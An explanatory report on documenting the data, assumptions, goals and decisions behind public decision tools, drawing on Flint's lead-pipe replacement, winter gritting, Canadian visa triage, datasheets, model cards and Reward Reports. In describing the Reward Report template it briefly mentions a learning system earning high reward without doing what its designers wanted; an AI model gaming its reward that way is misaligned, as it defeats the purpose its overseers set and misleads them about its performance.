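# Documenting the data, assumptions and decisions behind AI decision tools

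## Decision tools and what accountability requires

A decision tool is software that informs or makes a choice by predicting, ranking or recommending. Tax agencies use them to find returns that may be fraudulent, immigration departments use them to sort visa applications, and the city of Flint, Michigan, has used one to help decide which water pipes to dig up. The people who build a tool know where its data came from, what goal they gave it and which numbers they had to guess, but other people know these things only if somebody writes them down.

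In this field, documentation means records of the data, the model, the goal, the assumptions and the final decision. It is meant to let people outside the project, such as an auditor, a court or a rejected visa applicant, check the work.

### From a prediction to a decision

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis, divides models by the question they are used to answer. Descriptive models are used to answer "what is?", predictive models "what might be?" and prescriptive models "what should be done if?" A prescriptive model's recommendation is conditional, so it is only as good as the goal and assumptions behind it.

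Winter road gritting is an everyday case with steps that are easy to follow, because it needs only a forecast and a printed table, with no AI or optimiser. *Winter Service Operational Plan* (Bevan, 2023) sets out how Hertfordshire County Council, in England, decides when to salt its roads. By 06:00 the weather contractor sends a summary of the past 24 hours, including the lowest road temperatures. This summary is description, while the contractor's forecast of road surface temperature is prediction.

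A table in the plan turns the forecast into a recommendation. If the road surface may fall below 0.5°C and no rain, hoar frost or fog is expected, the recommendation is to salt wet roads before the frost and to watch the weather for dry roads, where action is unlikely. A duty officer must decide by 1pm whether to salt, taking into account salt left over from earlier runs and peak traffic. The officer checks the decision with a second officer and records it.

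The threshold is also somebody's choice. In May 2019 the council lowered it from 1.0°C to 0.5°C, so a forecast low of 0.8°C no longer called for salting. The plan's revision history gives the date of the change and the initials of the people who approved it, but no reason. A driver who skidded on such a night could not find out why the council had lowered the threshold.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

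A person can read every row of a gritting table. Some choices have far too many options for that, and an organisation may then turn to an optimisation tool, which is a decision tool that searches the allowed options for the one scoring best on a stated goal. Such a problem has four parts:

- Decision variables are the things the tool may choose, written together as x.
- The objective function, f, is the formula that scores each option. The tool maximises it, or minimises it where a low score is better, as with cost.
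- Constraints are rules that an option must satisfy to be considered at all.
- Parameters, written together as p, are the numbers people feed into the model, such as a cost, a forecast or a discount rate (the rate at which the model marks down future costs and benefits).

The general form is:

maximise f(x; p) over the options x that satisfy the constraints

The semicolon separates what the tool may change from what it must take as given.

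Flint is a real example. After lead got into the city's drinking water, the state and federal governments directed more than $125 million to replacing service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water system. Nobody had a reliable list of the homes with lead lines. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe in *ActiveRemediation* how they estimated the probability that each home had a lead line and recommended homes to officials for inspection and replacement. Their stated goal was to replace as many hazardous pipes as possible within a limited budget.

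In simplified form, let xᵢ be 1 if crews dig at home i and 0 if they do not. Let qᵢ be the probability that the pipe there is hazardous, cᵢ the expected cost of the dig, and B the budget. The problem is then:

maximise q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₙxₙ, subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B

A full replacement cost about $5,000, and contractors received about $2,500 for a dig that found only copper. If q is the probability that a home has a hazardous pipe, the expected cost there is 5,000q + 2,500(1 − q). When q is 0.9, the expected cost is $4,750, or about $5,280 for each hazardous pipe removed. When q is 0.2, the expected cost falls to $3,000, but the cost for each hazardous pipe removed rises to $15,000. The actual procedure also included paid inspections to improve the predictions. Abernethy and colleagues estimated its rate of unnecessary replacements at 2% and the potential savings at about $10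 million.

A plan can be bad even if its arithmetic is right. The city's records suggested that about 40% of an early batch of homes had lead pipes, but when crews dug, they found lead at 165 of 171. Anyone who had taken those records at face value would have started from badly wrong parameters.

The objective raises a different difficulty. When the replacement team chose the first 36 homes, it looked for pregnant women, children under six and high lead readings in the water. A count of hazardous pipes leaves out these factors and gives an empty house the same score as an occupied one, and about a third of Flint's homes were empty. Either goal can be defended, and more data on pipes will not settle which is right. Somebody has to choose, and other people can question the choice only if they know about it.

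### What it means to hold someone to account

People often use "accountability" as a general word for good government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower meaning that much of the research on algorithms has adopted. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is the person or body it answers to. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

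Suppose a driver skids on an untreated road in Hertfordshire and sues the council. The law requires the council to make sure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that snow or ice does not endanger safe passage along the road. The council is the actor and the court is the forum. The winter plan and the duty officer's record give the court information, but accountability also depends on the court being able to ask why the threshold was 0.5°C, judge whether the council did what was reasonably practicable, and order it to pay if it did not.

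For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is merely giving out information. These need not be formal punishments. In many countries ombudsmen cannot impose sanctions, and audit offices usually leave enforcement to parliament. Bad publicity can also be a consequence. The actor must also feel obliged to give an account to a specific forum. A description of a tool that a department posts voluntarily, for nobody in particular, may therefore fall short of even the first step.

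In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) asks whether AI itself can meet much the same test: a forum must be able to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions. With a public decision tool, it is usually more practical to treat the organisation that uses the software as the actor, because courts and parliaments already have ways to question organisations.

Even then it may be hard to find out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and decision tools make it worse. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In-house staff had helped design the system in 65% of cases, contractors or consultants in 41%, and outside organisations hired to build it in 32%. A record of who made and who approved each choice gives the forum a starting point for its questions.

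*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party to the accountability relationship, alongside the developers or operators of a system and the regulators who oversee them, because the public fits awkwardly into a relationship between two parties. Courts often settle disputes over harm. Including the public is useful for public decision tools because a regulator may be satisfied with documents that mean nothing to the people on whom the tool is used.

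### Why seeing inside a system is not enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford dispute the assumption that someone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They set out ten limits of transparency, some of which concern power. Exposure changes little if the organisation can put up with the publicity and nobody else has the means to act. Other limits concern understanding. Engineers with full access to a system sometimes cannot explain its mistakes, and the code and data of a system that keeps learning show only how it worked at one moment. *Transparent to whom* makes the related argument that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Bovens similarly describes open government as a prerequisite for accountability but no substitute for it.

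Canada's handling of temporary resident visas shows the gap in practice. The immigration department sorts these applications with an automated system and has published an impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the two documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system looks open in the documents. The model is a decision tree, a series of branching rules that a person can follow, and the reviewers praised its transparency. The department kept it over more complex models because it was easier to explain.

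The published assessment nevertheless gives little detail on which features of an application the model uses or how it sorts cases into tiers. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk call for a long answer, and many of the underlying test records are not public. Without this information, applicants compare bank balances, family ties and waiting times. In one post, a traveller had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and received a refusal that cited insufficient assets. The writer asked whether this was really too little.

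Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts fell into the groups specific to temporary resident visas, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as representative of public opinion. Part of the confusion also has a simpler explanation. According to the department, the system automates only favourable findings on eligibility, and officers make every refusal. The traveller could not have learned what was wrong with C$1,500 from even a perfect description of the model unless the department had also explained the officer's reasoning.

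Publication can even do some harm if people mistake it for full accountability. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, warns that selective disclosure can give the appearance of accountability without guaranteeing it. The study usefully distinguishes between registers as "endpoints" and as "entry points" for scrutiny. A register entry is worth much more when it leads to a named official, a fuller file and a right to complain.

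Records may also be unreliable. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces, so the figure is weak evidence of how common evasion is. The responses are enough to show that auditors should not assume well-ordered records are accurate.

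Records are still useful, because even a court with full power to question and punish a council needs to know what the council did.

### Who needs to know what

Forums want different information and judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. One document will therefore rarely suit them all. The table lists the main stakeholders in a decision tool and what each needs to know.

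| Stakeholder | Part in the decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose | Whether the goal matches the policy, how often the tool is wrong, and which assumptions could change the answer |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the analysis | Where the data came from, and what earlier analysts assumed and why |
| Operator | Uses the output in daily work | What the output means, which cases the tool does not suit, and when to override it |
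| Regulator | Checks that the organisation obeys the law | What the tool does, whom it affects, and what tests and safeguards are in place |
| Auditor | Examines legality, spending and results | Who decided what and when, and whether the same inputs give the same result |
| Affected person | Lives with the outcome | Which facts counted, why the case came out as it did, and how to challenge it |

The Government Analysis Function adds two roles inside government. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews the analyst's work, and an approver scrutinises the work of both.

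Commissioners can misread a correct figure. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sectors of five countries. One was building a model to predict car accidents for a regional police department. The data held 40 million records and very few crashes, so a model could be right nearly every time by predicting no crash. This looked like 100% accuracy to senior managers, but the model's precision, the share of its crash warnings that proved correct, was 20%. The modeller found that managers understood the result when it was presented as a one-in-five chance of an accident at a given place tomorrow.

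Operators should sometimes see less information than auditors. Canadian visa officers do not see the rules that the triage system applies or the results of its analysis, which keeps the system from swaying their judgement. An auditor would need to see both. Chappidi and colleagues usefully distinguish records about a system, such as its specification and risk assessment, from records the system produces in use, such as logs. An auditor needs both kinds to compare what should have happened with what did.

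Several kinds of record, most of them about a system, try to meet these needs:

- A datasheet is a structured document on how a dataset came into being, what it contains and what it suits.
- A model card is a short structured document on a trained model's intended use, performance and limits.
- A Reward Report is a living document on what a system optimises for, why, and how that changes after deployment.
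- An assumptions log is a register of each assumption, its effect and reliability, the reason for it, and who made and approved it.
- A decisions log is a register of each choice made during the work, with its date, its reason and who approved it.
- An algorithm register, or AI inventory, is a public list of the algorithmic or AI tools that an organisation or government uses.

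## Recording the data and the trained model

Flint's records badly understated how many homes had lead pipes. A table of addresses and pipe materials would not reveal this problem, because it does not show how old the entries are, who made them or whether anyone checked any of them against the pipes in the ground. Somebody has to record this information separately, in a datasheet for the data and a model card for any model trained on them.

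### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets. They wrote their questions both for the people who create a dataset and for the people who must decide whether to use it. Creators should read every question before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. There are seven groups:

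- Motivation covers the purpose of the dataset, who created it and who paid. A water company that records pipes only for billing has little reason to get the pipe material right.
- Composition covers what each entry represents, how many entries there are, and whether they form the whole population or a sample. Creators also describe missing values, known errors, confidential information and any groups of people that a reader could pick out.
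- Collection covers whether somebody observed each value directly, took it from another person's report or inferred it from other data, and whether anyone checked it. Creators give the dates, the sampling method, and who did the work and for what pay. If the data concern people, creators state whether those people knew, whether they consented and whether they could change their minds.
- Processing covers cleaning, labelling and the treatment of missing values. Creators state whether they kept the raw data, because without them an auditor cannot undo a bad correction.
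- Uses covers what people have already done with the data, what else the data would suit and what nobody should use them for.
- Distribution covers who outside the organisation may have the data, when, and under what licence or legal restriction.
- Maintenance covers who looks after the dataset, how to reach them, how they announce corrections and whether they keep old versions. An auditor who wants to rerun last year's decision needs last year's version.

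The questions about data collection would have helped most in Flint. Planners would have learned from an honest answer that nobody had checked the records by digging, and would have known to test a few before relying on the rest.

Gebru and colleagues changed the questions after testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers moved each one to the stage of work where it arises. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for facts instead. An analyst can usually say whether people received a notice about data collection, but may not be qualified to judge whether the notice was lawful. A public body writing its own template could copy both changes.

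Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. An auditor therefore still has to examine the data. They also oppose automating the writing of datasheets, because answering the questions is meant to make creators think about what they are doing. The same objection applies to having a language model draft the answers. Data that change constantly, such as readings from road sensors, need different questions. Creators might record the number of entries per second instead of a total.

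### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) propose a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. They want developers to report errors separately for each relevant group, and for combinations of groups such as older men, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. They illustrate the card's nine parts with a model that detects smiles in photographs.

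| Part | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and what type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect performance | Tests by age and gender, but not by race, skin type, camera or lighting |
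| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds, with reasons | Four error rates, all at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Which data tested the model, and why | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, as a basic proof of concept |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, or at least the mix of groups | A separate part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | The model often labelled older men as smiling when they were not |
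| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The photographs show public figures, and the developers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests and further advice | No data on race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

The metrics entry is especially important for a decision tool because a threshold turns a score into an action. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give both the threshold and the reason for it. A council that uses no machine learning could do the same for a salting threshold like Hertfordshire's. Developers should also list the different error rates and state which they prioritize. For example, the operators of a surveillance system may worry most about missing a suspect, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.

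A model card goes out of date when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues also made a card for a model that scores how toxic online comments are. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such terms more evenly, so a card for either version would mislead readers about the other.

A developer filling in a model card can still choose tests that flatter the model. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommend using it alongside other checks, including audits by outsiders.

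### FactSheets and Data Cards

Public bodies often buy a service that combines several models. A separate card for each model would not describe how they work together, and safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), written at IBM, proposed a document for the whole service. It is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. A FactSheet adds information on security, the origins of the service and how it may respond to untested situations. Arnold and colleagues also argue that suppliers should not be free to choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they could pick the ones that make the service look good.

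*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes Google's version of the datasheet, developed with 12 teams that made 22 cards. The template covers 31 topics. Entries run from brief to detailed, so a reader with little expertise can stop early. Creators also record what they do not know. People in Google's studies found this as important as the known facts, because a blank could mean either that the company was withholding the answer or that nobody knew it.

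Pushkarna and colleagues intend Data Cards only for readers with access to technical expertise. They recommend other documents for people who only use the resulting products, so a refused visa applicant would still need a plain explanation.

### When the data are inputs to a plan

Datasheets suit large collections of similar entries, such as photographs or past visa applications. A planning or allocation tool may depend just as heavily on a few numbers. In Flint, the figures of $5,000 for a full replacement and $2,500 for a dig that found only copper affect the expected cost of every home, but neither is a dataset in the usual sense.

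Several kinds of planning input need particular care. A forecast is the output of another model, so its record should show how earlier forecasts turned out. An engineering estimate depends on judgement, so readers need to know who made it. A cost quotation holds only for a stated job and period. A gap-filled series mixes measurements with guesses. For example, if a traffic counter fails for two weeks and an analyst copies in the previous year's figures, the record should mark that period.

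Each input needs a source, a date, a unit, a method, an error range and an owner. An entry for the $5,000 might name the contracts it came from and the date of the prices. The unit would be dollars per home, with a note on whether this includes repairing the pavement. The entry would also explain how the analyst calculated the average, give the lowest and highest costs crews had encountered, and name the person who will update the figure.

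The error range is easy to leave out and can change a decision. Suppose the weather contractor forecasts a lowest road temperature of 0.8°C, and its past forecasts have usually been within 1°C of the actual temperature. The road could be anywhere from −0.2°C to 1.8°C at its coldest. Under Hertfordshire's table, 0.8°C does not require salting, but a duty officer who sees the range knows the road may freeze.

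The UK government's AQuA Book uses a data log to record such inputs. The Government Analysis Function defines it as a register of the data in an analysis, which a governance group or stakeholder signs off after a risk assessment. The log should give the data's source, ownership and reliability, and details of any sensitivity analysis (a test of how much the results change when an input changes). Analysts may also set a "sunset date", after which the data must be refreshed or reviewed. If no direct measurements exist, they can use surrogate data, which measure something related. They should then examine how this affects the results and record the decision so that the assurer can check it.

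*Data log* (2021), a government template, has analysts rate each source red, amber or green, once for quality and once for suitability. Keeping the two ratings separate is sensible because they can differ. A national index of construction prices could be green for quality, because statisticians understand it well, but amber for suitability, because it is a poor guide to the price of digging in one city. Apart from these ratings, the template has space only for a title and a plain description, so an analyst could complete it without giving a date or an error range. A government guide to the *assumptions and issues log* is stricter, advising analysts to put a range around the central value where they can.

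The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) is an educational paper and is not binding. Its data inventory lists every source, with the type of data, a description of each field, where the organisation stores the data and when updates arrive. Other parts of the paper cover owners, dates and known weaknesses.

| Item | Datasheet (Gebru and colleagues) | Data log (Government Analysis Function) | Inventory and related records (International Actuarial Association) |
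|---|---|---|---|
| Source | How the creators acquired the data | Source | All internal and external sources |
| Date | Period of collection and first publication | Sunset date where appropriate | Period covered or date of extraction, and timing of updates |
| Unit | No specific question | No specific entry | Could go in the field descriptions |
| Method | Collection, sampling and processing | Use of surrogate or proxy data | Validation, cleaning and processing |
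| Error range | Description of errors and noise | Reliability and sensitivity analysis | Known weaknesses and their effects |
| Owner | Contact for the owner or manager | Owner and sign-off | Owners and stewards |

None of the three explicitly requires a unit or a numerical error range for each input. An organisation that adopts one of them should add both.

Planners often use data that other people collected, so they may be unable to answer every question on a datasheet. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, dropped or loosened several questions because the expert completing the sheet would rarely know how others had collected and cleaned the data, and was not responsible for keeping old versions available. For a public decision, it is safer to keep the question and write "unknown", so that a court or auditor can ask why the organisation relied on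 a number that nobody could trace.

### How developers fill in model cards

The fullest count of how many models have a model card comes from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or about 43%, had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

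| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The figures were typically averages over a whole test set, the kind of reporting that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to replace. Model-building software had apparently generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Automation can evidently fill a section that people leave empty, though here it used standard text.

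Liang and colleagues also tested in a trial whether better cards affect how many people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of 100 words or fewer. Each new card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models that received no new card. They estimated the effect of the cards by subtracting the change among the 92 models from the change among the 42, a method known as difference-in-differences.

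The cards were added in two batches, a week apart. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect in that batch.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. The 29% figure comes from 16 models and did not appear among the other 26, so it is weak evidence that cards increase use.

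Downloads measure adoption, so they don't show whether people scrutinised the models. The trial did not record how many people read the cards or questioned a model because of what they read. A card that states a model's limits plainly could even reduce downloads, which would be a good result if readers saw that the model did not suit their purpose.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found similar gaps when they read cards by hand for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. They sampled 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards from Hugging Face in July 2022. Sections on ethical considerations and on caveats each appeared in only one model card (0.3%). The section on intended use was empty in 31% of the model cards. Only 18% of the dataset cards documented where the data came from.

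*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found much the same pattern for public datasets. Creators documented uses and motivation best, and collection and processing worst. A planner needs the details of collection and processing to spot a problem like Flint's.

A narrower, more recent study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from AI ethics guidelines. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending in early 2025. All ten gave information on the quality of the data, training or results. Together, the five praised cards met only 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards met 11. The sample is small, but it favoured good or popular cards, so ordinary cards are probably no better.

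In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 of the nearly 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. Each was at least six months old and had at least two "likes". The most popular tenth had longer model cards and more code examples than the least popular 80%. Developers may write more once a model attracts users, so this does not show that long cards make models popular. Code examples are also more useful for running a model than for questioning it.

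Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, selected ten model cards and ten datasheets as high-quality examples. They judged that, on average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets could help engineers write requirements for a system. A public body could use such documents when it drafts a contract, but it would have to tidy them first, because many were repetitive and they mixed broad statements with fine technical detail.

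None of these later studies repeated Liang and colleagues' section-by-section count on the same scale. Nothing in them suggests that the gaps have closed, but the 2022 percentages may no longer hold because Hugging Face has grown about 36-fold. Most models on the site are also general-purpose components, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the tools that public bodies use.

### What a model card leaves out of an optimisation tool

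Even a complete model card would cover only part of a tool like Flint's. It would describe the model that estimates the probability that each home has a hazardous pipe, but not the goal and budget, which also affect which homes the crews visit.

Suppose the city has $5,000 left and is considering two homes. Home A is empty and has a 0.9 probability of a hazardous pipe. Home B has a small child and a probability of 0.8. The expected costs are $4,750 and $4,500, so the city can afford only one. If the goal is to remove as many hazardous pipes as possible, the tool recommends home A. If the city counts a hazardous pipe twice where a small child lives, home B scores 1.6 and the tool recommends home B. The predictions and the model card are the same in both cases. A reader who wants to know why the city chose home B needs the objective function and the reason for the double weight, which belong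 in a document such as a Reward Report.

Trade-offs are missing too. In the example, choosing home B puts the child first but removes 0.1 fewer hazardous pipes on average. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that ethics guidelines often discuss trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, and that suppliers are asked to explain them in FactSheets. The model-card template doesn't call for an explanation, and none of the ten cards they examined contained one.

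A model card also has no place for rejected options, because a predictive model does not choose between options. If the owner of home A asks why the crew skipped it, the city needs a record showing that the tool evaluated the home, what score the home received, and which weight or constraint put it behind home B. Some options, such as replacing every pipe on a street in one visit, never reach the tool, and only the people who set up the problem can record why they left them out.

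## Recording what an optimisation tool optimises

With the two Flint homes, doubling one weight changed the tool's recommendation. Changing a limit, such as the budget, can also change it. An invented example with three flood-defence schemes is small enough to check by hand.

### How the goal and limits change the answer

Suppose a council has £10 million for flood defences. It can build any of three schemes, but it cannot build part of one. The table lists each scheme and each pair of schemes.

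| Plan | Cost | Damage avoided | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6m | £15m | 2,000 |
| B | £5m | £9m | 4,000 |
| C | £4m | £7m | 3,000 |
| A and C | £10m | £22m | 5,000 |
| B and C | £9m | £16m | 7,000 |
| A and B | £11m | £24m | 6,000 |

The best plan the council can afford is A and C if it wants to avoid as much damage as possible, but B and C if it wants to protect as many people as possible. The flood forecasts are the same in both cases. Property prices may explain part of the difference. Scheme A avoids £7,500 of damage for each person it protects and scheme B only £2,250, so a goal measured in pounds could favour a few people with expensive homes.

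The council could also combine the two goals by giving each person protected a weight in pounds and adding the total to the damage avoided. At £3,000 a person, both affordable pairs score £37 million. Below that figure the tool recommends A and C, and above it B and C, so £3,000 is the weight's switching value. Residents who are told only that the tool "balances damage and people" cannot tell whether the weight is above or below £3,000.

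Suppose the council keeps the damage goal but requires the plan to protect at least 6,000 people. The tool then recommends B and C. A resident who knew only about the damage goal would wonder why the council had not chosen a plan that avoids £6 million more damage. The level of the requirement also matters. At 5,000 people it would change nothing, because A and C together already protect that many, and above 7,000 no affordable plan would meet it.

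The budget is also a constraint. With £11 million and no requirement about people, the best plan is A and B, which avoids £24 million of damage, £2 million more than the best plan at £10 million. This plan also protects exactly 6,000 people, which meets the requirement. If the requirement is in force, the same extra £1 million raises the damage avoided from £16 million to £24 million. Councillors who set the budget at one meeting and the requirement at another might never learn this unless an analyst reran the tool and recorded the results.

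Budgets have a similar effect on tools that allocate places to people. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules. Under the first, an agency serves the highest-ranked group, then the next, until no places are left. Under the second, it gives each group a fixed share of places. Suppose a housing service has 100 applicants, 50 with high needs and 50 with medium needs. Under a strict ranking with 60 places, everyone with high needs gets a place and those with medium needs have a 20% chance. With 50 places, those with medium needs have no chance. If the service instead reserves 60% of places for people with high needs, high-need and medium-need applicants have chances of 72% and 48% with 60 places, and 60% and 40% with 50. Under a "highest need first" policy, a medium-need applicant's chance can therefore depend heavily on the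 budget, which the policy may not mention.

### Where an optimisation can go wrong

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides the use of optimisation into four stages and traces six problems to them. In modelling, people choose the decision variables, objective and constraints. In measurement, they decide what to count and how. In computing, they solve the problem, often after simplifying it. In application, they act on the answer.

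| Stage | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Analysts omit a value, or wrongly make it a constraint or an objective | A shirt maker minimises the cost of cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
| Modelling | Analysts treat linked decisions as separate | A transport authority decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and only then sets the toll, though each affects traffic |
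| Modelling | Analysts neglect other people's interests and choices | A company board without worker representatives spends its earnings on dividends and not on pay |
| Measurement | The numbers are imprecise or biased | A health-care tool predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and recommended help for too few Black patients |
| Computing | Analysts misuse a simplified problem or an approximate method | An analyst solves an easier problem and calls the answer optimal for the original |
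| Application | Officials treat "optimal" as a justification | A university describes its admissions policy as optimal without giving the goal |

An omission may be careless or deliberate. The shirt maker's managers may not have known about the factory, or they may have known and ignored it. Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which from the model, because the formula is the same in both cases. An investigator needs a record of what the managers considered and their reasons for the omission.

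Making a value a constraint rules out options that fall below a minimum, but gives no credit for exceeding it. If a city requires a developer to include a minimum number of low-rent flats, a developer maximising profit will tend to build only that many. Laufer and colleagues contrast two ways to run a city's transport. Private companies could maximise profit while providing a required level of access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and cost, but they could produce very different bus networks. A record that only lists "access" among the things considered would not show which arrangement was used.

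Measurement errors can do more harm in an optimisation tool than in a simple forecast, because the tool searches for high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Laufer and colleagues describe how this problem affected investors who used optimisation to choose shares. The method gave too much weight to the assets with the largest estimation errors, and sometimes did worse than splitting the money equally. The flood tool has the same weakness. If an engineer overestimates the damage scheme A avoids, the council becomes more likely to build it. The error ranges of the chosen options therefore deserve the closest check.

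The flood example also illustrates the computing stage. Large problems are often too hard to solve exactly, so analysts drop a rule to make them easier, which mathematicians call a relaxation. Suppose an analyst lets the tool choose parts of schemes. The best answer for £10 million is then all of A and four-fifths of B, which on paper avoids £22.2 million of damage. No plan made of whole schemes can avoid more, so A and C, which together avoid £22 million, must be within £0.2 million of the best possible plan. But four-fifths of a flood wall may protect nobody, and an analyst who dropped the unfinished scheme would be left with A alone, which avoids £15 million.

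The optimality gap is the difference between a plan's score and the best score that any plan could have. Here the ceiling proves that the gap for A and C is at most 0.9%. Analysts who use a method without such a guarantee should say that they do not know whether their plan is good or poor.

Recording dates would help with the last problem in the table. Laufer and colleagues argue that anyone can make a decision "optimal" by choosing the right objective and constraints. An official who already wanted B and C could run the flood tool, see that it recommended A and C, and then add the requirement to protect 6,000 people. The final model would look exactly like one in which councillors had set the requirement a year earlier for good reasons. An auditor could tell the two apart only if somebody had recorded when the requirement was added and who asked for it.

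Laufer and colleagues recommend documentation as one remedy but do not offer a template. They suggest that existing work on documenting models, datasets and reinforcement learning may offer lessons for optimisation.

### Reward Reports

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score, or reward. The formula for the reward does the same job as an objective function. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that designers explain this formula in a Reward Report, so that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups could examine what a system optimises and, if necessary, challenge it in court.

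Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections:

- System details cover who runs the system, who wrote the report, when the reward formula applies, whom to contact and where to read more.
- Optimisation intent covers the goal and why a learning system suits it better than fixed rules. Designers list the measures in the reward and where they came from. They also list oversight metrics, which they watch but leave out of the reward, and known failures, such as a system earning a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.
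- Institutional interface covers which agency's work the system takes over, who else has an interest in it, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and how people can contest them.
- Implementation covers how designers built the reward and chose the scale of each part. It also covers what the system can observe and do, how designers measure these things, the algorithm, the flow of data, the limits of the model and any technical tricks that strongly affect results.
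- Evaluation covers the test environment, the results, how well tests predict behaviour in real use, and the standards the system must meet. Designers can also compare results under different specifications.
- System maintenance covers how often people will revisit the report, which events should trigger an earlier update, and a changelog of what changed and why.

One of the sample reports is for a traffic controller built with Project Flow, a simulator for self-driving vehicles. The deployment is hypothetical. In the story, California's transport department, Caltrans, uses the controller at a motorway exit in Oakland. It advises connected self-driving cars on lanes, acceleration and braking, so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic for everyone behind them. The reward at each moment is:

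r = v\* − |v\* − v| − α × (sum over the self-driving cars of max(h\* − hᵢ, 0))

Here v is the speed of the traffic and v\* is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The gap in seconds between car i and the vehicle in front is hᵢ, and h\* is the desired minimum of one second. The weight α is 0.1. A simulated run ends when vehicles collide, so the constant v\* at the start of the formula gives a long run without a crash a higher total.

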